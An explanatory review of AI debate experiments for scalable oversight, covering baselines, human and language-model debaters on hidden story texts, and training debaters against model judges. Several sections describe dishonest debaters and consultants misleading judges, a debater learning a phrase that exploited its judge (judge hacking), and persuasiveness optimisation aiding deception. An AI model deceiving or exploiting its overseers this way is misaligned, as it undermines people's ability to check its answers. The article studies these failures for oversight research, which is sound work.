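# Experiments on AI debate: when arguing models help a weaker judge

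## What a debate experiment compares

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who could not reliably answer it alone reads the arguments and gives a verdict. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that keep working once AI systems outperform their supervisors. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018. Since 2022, several groups have tested it with language models, the systems behind chatbots, and with people playing the same roles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in some of these experiments and made no difference or made them worse in others. The results differ partly because the groups compared debate with different things.

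In computer science, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote or converge on an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because when the models vote among themselves, there is no weaker judge who has to decide which model to believe.

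### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, or weigh every merit of both places, because each agent has a reason to raise the fact that hurts the other's case.

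The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an agent that states a falsehood will lose easily, and two agents that play well will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If not, the game rewards whichever agent misleads better. Irving and colleagues noted that the premise could fail if judges cling to what they already believed or cannot follow the refutation. An argument from complexity theory gave them some hope that a limited judge could settle very hard questions through debate, but they treated the premise as something to test by experiment.

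In the game Irving and colleagues described, the agents pick their own answers and may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experimenters instead assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, as Irving and colleagues did in their own first test. They reasoned that if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy and an agent trained to win would learn it. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time.

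### A weak judge and a known answer

Any method of this kind is hard to test, because if a system is more capable than its supervisors, nobody can tell whether their verdict on it was right.

The usual way around this problem is sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then use the oversight method to try to get reliable work out of the model. The specialists aren't allowed to help and only mark the result at the end. In one of the paper's examples, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from the research literature but also from a lot of outdated and debunked material. They are in the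 position everyone would be in with a stronger system, but here specialists can check the answers.

Bowman and colleagues simplified this further by choosing multiple-choice questions and using the answer key in place of the specialists. Most debate experiments do the same, but they differ in how they make the judge weaker. In the hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a document, typically a short story of several thousand words, and the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. In the visible-problem setting, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less capable model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* for adding such tasks, because a superhuman system would have an advantage in reasoning and skill as well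 as information.

A small model is a cheap but imperfect substitute for a human judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used weak models in place of human supervisors for a related purpose. They warned that the mistakes weak models make today may differ in kind from those people will make with superhuman systems. A debate that corrects a small model's arithmetic mistakes may do little to change a person's settled convictions.

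### The baselines

Suppose a judge choosing between two options reaches 80 percent accuracy after reading debates. That figure means little without knowing how accurate the same judge would have been using another method. Guessing would give 50 percent, but it is a poor comparison because it is not a proposed method for supervising AI.

The simplest comparison is with direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the options but no arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that without this comparison, accuracy after a debate mixes the effect of the debate with what the judge already knew. Higher accuracy after a debate than with direct answering shows that the arguments helped. This improvement is easy to achieve in the hidden-text setting, because the judge working alone lacks the story and almost any accurate detail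 from it will help. It is much harder to achieve when the judge can see the whole problem, because the debaters can contribute only better reasoning.

A closely related baseline applies when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, without any argument for it, and marks the answer right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues regard this as the nearest equivalent to the common practice of having one model grade another's output.

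Assigned consultancy comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single expert, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the consultant. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge has the same amount to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is part of how developers train most chatbots. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Assigned consultancy simulates the worst case, in which a persuasive expert has no one to contradict it.

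*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But real chatbots are not wrong half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a win over assigned consultancy shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used this baseline, also call it weak.

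In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers instead of one assigned by coin toss. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the term originally meant a consultant that was also trained to make its choice and its justification as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues, and later Recchia and colleagues, used models without that training. Even so, the baseline is hard to beat because strong models are usually right on the questions that experimenters use. A judge who agrees with everything therefore scores well, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that such a judge could outscore any oversight method while providing no oversight. This makes a win over open consultancy stronger evidence than a win over the assigned form, while a loss to it may mean only that the model was seldom wrong.

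The judge with full access reads the hidden text and then answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call this the expert judge and treat its score as a reasonable upper bound. If a judge who saw only the debate matched that score, the debate would have conveyed everything in the text that mattered. In the visible-problem setting nothing is hidden, so the stronger model's own accuracy has to serve as the upper bound. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, strong evidence for debate would be a score clearly above direct answering and, where there is a hidden text, equal to that of the judge who has read it.

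### A worked example

In an invented example, a judge answers 100 two-option problems and can see each one in full. Working alone, the judge gets 70 right. In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends the right answer on 50 problems, and the judge agrees on 45 of them. The consultant defends the wrong answer on the other 50, and the judge rejects that answer on only 15, for a total of 60 right. With debate, the judge gets 68 right.

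Debate beat consultancy by 8 points, but the judge would have scored 2 points higher without the debaters. The lone consultant lowered the judge's score by 10 points, and adding an opponent recovered 8 of them. A paper that reported only the debate and consultancy scores would make debate look more helpful than it was. The comparison is useful if the judge has to listen to somebody, but it doesn't support the idea that debate lifts a weak judge above its own ability, as scalable oversight requires.

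The same numbers show how much hangs on the baseline in a common summary measure, performance gap recovered. Burns and colleagues introduced it to express how far weak supervision had brought a strong model towards its full ability. Carried over to debate, it reads:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A value of 0 means that the method matched the baseline, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is the stronger model's score on its own, 80 of the hundred problems. With direct answering as the baseline, debate recovers (68 − 70) / (80 − 70), or minus 20 percent of the gap. With assigned consultancy as the baseline, the same debates recover (68 − 60) / (80 − 60), or plus 40 percent. The measure is also unstable when the gap is narrow. With a baseline of 70 and a ceiling of 72, one more correct verdict raises the result by 50 percentage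 points.

Suppose the consultant now chooses its side, and the judge believes it as readily as before. It helps to split the problems by whether the stronger model's own answer is right.

| How the verdict is reached | Correct verdicts where the model is right (80 problems) | Correct verdicts where the model is wrong (20 problems) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Debate | 56 | 12 | 68 |
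| Open consultancy | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Always accepting the model's answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Deferring to the model without any supervision gives the best total. Debate catches the most errors, but only slightly more than the judge alone, and it also rejects 24 good answers. Recchia and colleagues want every protocol compared with simple deference to the model, shown in the bottom row. Overall accuracy can hide these differences, so whenever the model chooses its own side, it matters to separate errors caught from good answers rejected.

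Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and would replace judge accuracy with a different measure. They calculate how much more the judge believes an agent that argues for the truth than one that argues for a falsehood, as log *p*(true) − log *p*(false). If the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. In consultancy those probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to one. With this measure, nobody has to guess how often a future model will choose to lie. It does assume that current models told to deceive will do so roughly as a real deceiver would, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list as a limitation.

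### "Verifiable" and "open-ended"

Researchers often say that debate suits verifiable claims and struggles with open-ended ones. Each of those words covers several things.

The judge may be able to verify a claim during the debate. Michael and colleagues let debaters show the judge short passages from the story, highlighted so that the judge knows they are word for word. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, a program compares each quotation with the text and labels it as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only the verified ones. Something of this sort is necessary because, as Irving and colleagues had explained, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin fell heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. The check shows that the words occur in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean.

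Elasky and colleagues use the word differently when they call their code and logic tasks programmatically verifiable. Test cases determine whether a program works, and a puzzle solution must match a hidden grid exactly. The experimenter can therefore score the judge afterwards, but the judge still has to decide from the problem, the answer and the arguments.

A debate can easily have one of these properties without the other. In a debate over whether a minimum wage is fair, with checked quotations from the relevant studies, the judge would have something to verify, but the experimenter would have no answer key. So the statement that debate works on verifiable claims could mean that judges need evidence they can check. It could also mean merely that researchers can measure success only where an answer key exists, which would leave open how well debate works elsewhere.

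"Open" and "open-ended" are even more ambiguous. In open consultancy and open debate, "open" refers to the choice of side. Kenton and colleagues let one debater take the answer it prefers and give the opponent the other, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose even to agree. People also call a task open-ended when the model must produce its own answer instead of picking from two. One example is writing a computer program, though a test suite can still settle whether the program runs correctly. In the strictest sense, an open-ended question has no agreed answer, as with the merits of a short story, so judge accuracy can't be measured. Michael and colleagues also contrast debate with "open-ended dialogue", in which a person chats freely with a model.

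An experiment can be open in one respect and closed in another. Elasky and colleagues let the model choose its side and write its own answers, but every answer is either right or wrong. They describe the claim that their result carries over to "fuzzier" work, such as creative writing or designing scientific experiments, as an untested hypothesis.

### Verdicts and training

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems. Copies of a model would argue against each other many times, with the judge's verdicts as rewards, and the model would gradually learn what wins. Once trained, it would answer questions without a debate or a judge. The relevant measure is therefore answer accuracy, the share of the model's own answers that are correct.

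In most experiments, researchers prompt existing models to argue, rather than training them through debate, and count how often the judge is right. Kenton and colleagues, who worked this way, call the result a proxy for debate's value in training and think it makes sense to check the judge's verdicts first. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that so far the supervisor can become more accurate, while the aim is to train more accurate models.

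A judge can reach good verdicts when the debaters haven't been trained to persuade it, but do badly after thousands of rewarded debates have trained them to exploit its mistakes. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the signal that trains it. It can happen whether the judge is a person or another model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Training could also help, by producing debaters that find the decisive flaw more often than an untrained model does. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had already been trained for honesty, which may have weakened the dishonest side and made lies look easier to spot than they will be.

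Some researchers use best-of-N sampling to approximate training with less compute. They draw several arguments from a model, have another model rate how persuasive each one is, and keep the highest-rated one. This shows how optimizing for persuasiveness tends to change the arguments, but the method can only select among arguments that the model already produces.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on the purpose. For someone who wants a single answer, rejecting a right one is about as bad as accepting a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, accepting a wrong answer is worse, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

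## Human debaters and human judges on texts the judge cannot read

Researchers at New York University ran the first debate experiments on long texts with people in every role. The human debaters stood in for future AI systems and had an advantage over the judge because they had read the story. In two experiments published in 2022, arguments for both sides did not help the judges. In a third, published in 2023, judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single consultant. All three experiments took their questions from the same dataset but differed in almost everything else.

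### The stories and the questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. Hired writers read a whole text and then wrote questions with four options each. One group of people answered the questions with no time limit, and another had 45 seconds per question, which is enough to skim or to search for a keyword. Pang and colleagues labelled a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, which was the case for about half of the questions. To estimate human accuracy, they had three new readers answer a sample of the questions without a time limit. The majority vote matched the answer key 93.5 percent of the time, and 89.1 percent of the time on hard questions.

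For debate, the experimenters kept only two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is almost no help to the judge. Michael and colleagues asked their judges before the first speech how likely each option was to be right, and in 91 percent of debates the judges gave both a probability between 45 and 55 percent.

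### Written arguments and a judge who can skim

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

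The judges were 194 crowdworkers who could look through the whole story but had only 90 seconds per question, too little time to read it all. Some saw the story alone, some also saw the excerpts that the writers had chosen for both answers, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Excerpts improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, both the hurried and the careful readers of the original dataset had singled out the same wrong option. Judges got 68.0 percent of these right with the story alone, 73.3 percent with excerpts, and 71.7 percent with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

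The time limit does not seem to be the reason. Most judges answered before it ran out, and accuracy was nearly the same in a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Distrust may have played a part. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had stopped using the arguments or had never used them, because the arguments were so often misleading. But judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Another explanation, which Parrish and colleagues suggested, is that the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other's case.

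Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation next in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They had freelancers write a rebuttal to each existing argument, recruited better judges by keeping the top 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain. With excerpts but no arguments, judges were right 74.8 percent of the time on both occasions. With arguments, they were right 72.8 percent of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2 percent after. When the bonuses gave judges more reason to abstain, they gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

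The researchers suspected that the questions caused the negative result. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both options could be defended, although one was better. Bad writing is an unlikely cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. They also judged that 85 to 90 percent of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to answer. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) described the follow-up as a quick test of whether fuller debates on this task would work. He remained optimistic about debate, but not about this task with so little time and discussion.

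### Debaters who answer back

Michael and colleagues used the same stories but changed the rest of the experiment. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team, and the same people served as debaters and judges. The researchers used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The judge never saw the story. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the text. After each round, the judge asked questions, stated a new probability and decided whether to continue the debate.

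One of their transcripts, about why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans, shows how this can work. One debater says Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quotes him as saying, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine, and after the opening speeches the judge gives this answer a 70 percent chance. The other debater says Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for a plan of his own, and quotes a passage in which he plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge asks how the two scenes fit together, learns that the planting comes after the sale, and ends 99 percent sure of the scapegoat answer, which is correct. Another judge, who had the same question in a consultancy, heard only the argument about trouble for the Americans and got it wrong. Michael and colleagues picked this example because it was interesting,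 so it doesn't show how often debate works this way.

The experiment also included GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as debater and as consultant, always with human judges.

| Who argued | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
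| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Debates between people were 68 percent as long as consultancies and revealed 3.5 percent of the story, compared with 5.8 percent for consultancies. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent, because the debaters thought some of the official answers were disputable or wrong. Debate closed 80 percent of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, and 54 percent of the gap between consultancy and the ceiling. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, called debate's 84 percent accuracy "good but not perfect" and doubted that much easy improvement was left on this dataset.

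Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's stated confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. Judges of human debates had the lowest error, but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale, where verdicts given with at least 95 percent confidence were right 88 percent of the time. The scoring rule penalized such mistakes heavily. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who gave each answer a 50 percent chance at the outset scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, which means consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had given each answer a 50 percent chance at the outset.

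The evidence for the 10-point gain in accuracy is fragile. Its p-value is 0.04, and by the same kind of test, one or two more wrong verdicts in the debates would have pushed it above the usual threshold of 0.05. After adjusting for differences between individual judges, the p-value was 0.0487. The groups also differed in how experienced the judges were. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy baseline only in June, when the judges had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to question a consultant.

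The size of debate's gain over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant lies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. If half of the consultancies were dishonest, as the design intended, an overall accuracy of 74 percent means that judges were right about 88 percent of the time with an honest consultant, which is slightly better than with debate. The opponent in a debate protected judges from a lying expert, which is what Michael and colleagues set out to test, but there is no sign that debate beats an honest expert.

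### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen debates and two dozen consultancies, and tagged each with one or more causes. In 52 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate largely removes that problem, because the opponent has a strong incentive to supply the evidence.

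In 46 percent of the failed debates, the honest debater missed evidence that would have helped, and in 38 percent the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Judges also stopped too soon. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other, and another 8 percent came immediately after the judge switched sides. Michael and colleagues think a compulsory extra round would fix this. It might, but they don't report how many correct verdicts also came after one round, so we can't tell from these figures whether stopping early made a wrong verdict more likely.

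"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" expects better debaters to make debate more accurate, because an honest debater would miss less, and consultancy less accurate, because a liar would hide more. It also cites its GPT-4 sessions as evidence. GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer alone, but only 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Some judges found that it might give away the correct answer if they asked it to summarize the whole story. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35 percent of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. Replacing it with skilled people therefore raised judges' accuracy from 78 to 84 percent in debate and lowered it from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy.

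That fits the prediction, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result. The comparison also has only two levels of skill, and human debaters differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at lying in particular.

### Why the later experiment found a gain

| | One turn | Two turns | No fixed limit |
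|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | Freelance writers | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | The same 19 people |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Argument and rebuttal | Rounds until the judge stops |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After each round |
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes per judgment | Debaters' quotations only |
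| Baseline | Story alone, or story with excerpts | Story with excerpts | Assigned consultancy |
| Effect of debate | No gain over excerpts | No gain over excerpts | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. Their debaters always faced the possibility of another round, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not consult the story.

The number of turns alone probably doesn't explain it. Rebuttals changed nothing in the two-turn experiment, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between models. A debate without a fixed end could still work differently, because a debater who lies can never be sure of having the last word. The only evidence on the judge's questions comes from a pilot in which Michael and colleagues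 tried debates with a silent judge. They found that basic confusions went uncorrected and that debaters often stopped too early, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy.

Access to the story is a more convincing explanation. A judge who can already get around 70 percent right by skimming has less to gain from arguments and can do without them. But the skimming judges could still improve, since the excerpts raised their accuracy by about five points on questions where both groups of readers had picked out the same wrong option.

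The three explanations leave out the difference in baselines, which may matter most. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. The answer to the first question can be no and the answer to the second yes without any conflict. A debate judge sees quotations selected by both sides, while a consultancy judge sees only one side's. The gain that Michael and colleagues found could therefore come largely from the second set of quotations, with the arguments contributing little. Settling this would require judges who cannot see the story to read both sides' quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues included that condition in the pilot for their two-turn experiment, but they used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit,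 and did not report how accurate the judges were without the story.

Skill and the choice of questions are just as hard to separate, because all of this changed at once between the experiments. The student debaters had experience, regular feedback and a leaderboard, and they judged as well as debated. The stricter filter on questions removed some of the debatable ones that Parrish and colleagues had blamed for their result.

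Michael and colleagues also had no direct-answering condition, though their judges' opening probabilities suggest that accuracy would have been close to chance. Khan and colleagues later included this condition in an experiment that used language models as debaters. Their human judges were right 60 percent of the time without arguments and 88 percent with debate.

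## Language-model debaters quoting a hidden text

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges did no better when GPT-4 argued both sides than when it acted as a lone consultant. Two other groups soon had more success with language models in the hidden-text setting. Researchers at Anthropic trained a debater and a judge together in 2023. At about the same time, Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2024, which gave debate its strongest early support. Both groups used 2023 models, such as Claude 2 and GPT-4-Turbo, which are far less capable than newer systems.

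### Training a debater and a judge together

Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested debate between versions of Claude 2 on two-option questions from QuALITY, the story dataset from the human experiments. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so the researchers shortened the debate to one long argument per side. The debater argued for each answer in turn without seeing the opposing argument. A judge model that could not see the story then read both arguments and chose an answer.

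The researchers trained the debater and the judge at the same time. They used reinforcement learning to reward the debater according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the other one. They trained the judge by supervised learning, adjusting its predictions to match the correct answers to its training questions. They also used best-of-N sampling, with the judge's confidence as the score.

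Bowman reported that judge accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent during training and that the debater gained about 100 Elo points. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead over an opponent corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. Bowman took these results to mean that the whole system got better at finding the truth even though the dishonest side was also becoming more effective.

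The accuracy figures come from 500 questions that neither model had trained on. A judge that saw only the question and the options scored about 67 percent on them throughout, so it could often guess the answer. The advantage of debate over this direct answering grew from about 6 points to about 11.

The researchers also trained the judge, which probably produced most of the gain. It isn't clear that stronger debaters helped, because when the researchers compared debaters of different strengths in front of the same judge, they found no strong relationship between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy. Training the judge alongside the debater also stopped an early case of judge hacking. In the first runs, before the judge was trained as well, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might look right at first glance, and the judge found this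 convincing.

The researchers called the protocol promising in a simple and constrained setting. They tried only one kind of task, used no human judges, and did not test debate with models deliberately trying to defeat it. The judge's accuracy also fell sharply when a strong debater faced a weak one, because the stronger debater could often win with the wrong answer.

### Three rounds with checked quotations

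Khan and colleagues restored the exchange between the debaters. Their debates ran for three rounds, and both models wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. Khan and colleagues prompted them to open with the context a judge who hadn't read the story would need, then attack the opponent's case, and finally answer the opponent's criticisms. Each debater planned its argument in a private scratchpad and could write up to 150 words per round. A consultant could write up to 300, so debates and consultancies had the same limit of 900 words in total.

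The program that checked the debaters' quotations ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required an exact match, so it marked a quotation as unverified even if a single word was wrong by accident. When Khan and colleagues relabelled the quotations in finished debates, the judge's accuracy barely changed, because under the first version of its prompt the judge model gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. After they made the instructions stricter, accuracy rose when they marked the dishonest debater's quotations as unverified and fell when they marked the honest debater's that way.

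Model judges also preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse, so the researchers enforced the word limits strictly. Some judges favoured the answer in a particular position. To offset this, each model judge read every debate twice, the second time with the two answers and their arguments swapped.

Khan and colleagues mostly used best-of-N sampling to make the debaters more persuasive, usually with 16 versions of each argument. Another model, which like the judge could not see the story, read each version beside a stock reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right. The researchers kept the version that made this model most confident in the debater's answer. They also tried critique and revision, in which a model with access to the story suggested improvements, such as a better quotation, and the debater rewrote its argument. This helped, but less than best-of-N.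 Neither method used the answer key.

Khan and colleagues chose 21 human judges from an initial 30 based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They used these criteria because people supervising a superhuman system would have no answer key for selecting judges. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

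| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only (direct answering) | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both kinds of judge. For the model judge, this closed 62 percent of the gap between direct answering and the score with full access to the story. The ceiling for people is less certain because Khan and colleagues did not test anyone who had read the story. They took the 89 percent figure from the dataset's readers and expected the true figure to be higher, since they had kept only questions that every careful reader answered correctly. For human judges, debate closed 97 percent of the gap if the ceiling is 89 percent, or 70 percent of it if the ceiling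 is 100 percent.

The 54 percent is the consultancy score, although Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* described it as coming from "debate-free" tests, which sounds like direct answering. For human judges, debate beat consultancy by a wide margin when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and more narrowly when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultancy's lower accuracy came mostly from consultants who defended the wrong answer.

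With only 47 questions, each one counts for about 2 points of a model judge's score. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate still beat consultancy and direct answering with every judge model they tried. The human score for direct answering came from a separate batch of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice. A harder batch could account for some of the difference, but probably not much, since people's accuracy was between 86 and 92 percent in every batch where they read finished debates between GPT-4 models.

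Human judges also had a better sense than the model judge of when they might be wrong. They tended to be underconfident after debates. The 65 percent of verdicts they gave with at least 75 percent confidence were right 94 percent of the time, so a supervisor could send the less confident ones for a closer look. The model judge was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and was more than 98 percent sure both times.

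When several people judged the same question, combining their verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Each person had read a separately generated debate, so the gain could have come from averaging out mistakes by the judges or by the debaters.

### Persuasiveness without an answer key

Khan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when developers reward persuasiveness instead of correctness, because they can measure persuasiveness without an answer key. Their measure is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice and exchanged answers in between. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings, E₁ and E₂, to the average win rates:

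average win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The researchers made 20 debaters by combining four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and critique. The debaters met in 40 pairings on 291 questions, and their wins determined their persuasiveness ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The researchers used the answer key only at this stage, to count correct verdicts. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

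This is surprising at first, because a more persuasive debater is also a more persuasive liar. To explain it, Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a debater meets its own copy, the predicted judge accuracy is:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating when wrong − rating when right)/400))

The formula's predicted accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. For example, a hypothetical debater has a rating of 150 when it defends the right answer and 50 when it defends the wrong one, so the predicted accuracy is 64 percent. Best-of-N sampling then raises the ratings to 350 and 150. The debater has improved at defending both answers, but it has improved more at defending the right one, so predicted accuracy rises to 76 percent. Khan and colleagues likewise found that their most persuasive debaters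 gained the largest advantage from having the right answer.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend, and part of the reason is arithmetic. When the consultant's answer is wrong half the time, accuracy depends on how often the judge accepts it in each case:

judge accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

A consultant that always persuaded the judge would produce an accuracy of 50 percent. Since the judge accepts nearly every right answer, the consultant can become more persuasive only by getting more wrong answers accepted. The model judge's score of 54 percent means it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Best-of-N sampling also helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending the truth,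 which left more room to improve at deception.

Debate has no such built-in decline. If both sides improved equally, accuracy would stay the same, so its rise reflects something about how these models argue. The models were probably not just too honest to deceive anybody, because they misled the judge very effectively when they had no opponent.

Because the models tended to be honest, debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which gave the judge an easy correct verdict and made debate look better than it was. When Khan and colleagues gave these debaters tips on how to deceive, judge accuracy went up, because the debaters more often admitted that they were defending the wrong answer. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing prompts that helped debaters win on both sides and by using the same prompt for honest and dishonest debaters, but they said they did not know whether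 debate would work with deceptive models.

The evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy is also narrower than the plot might suggest. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, so the plot partly compares capable models with weaker ones. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations and invented fewer. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, so in this experiment persuading the judge partly depended on quoting accurately. Developers couldn't rely on persuasive debaters to quote accurately if the judge responded to confidence or charm.

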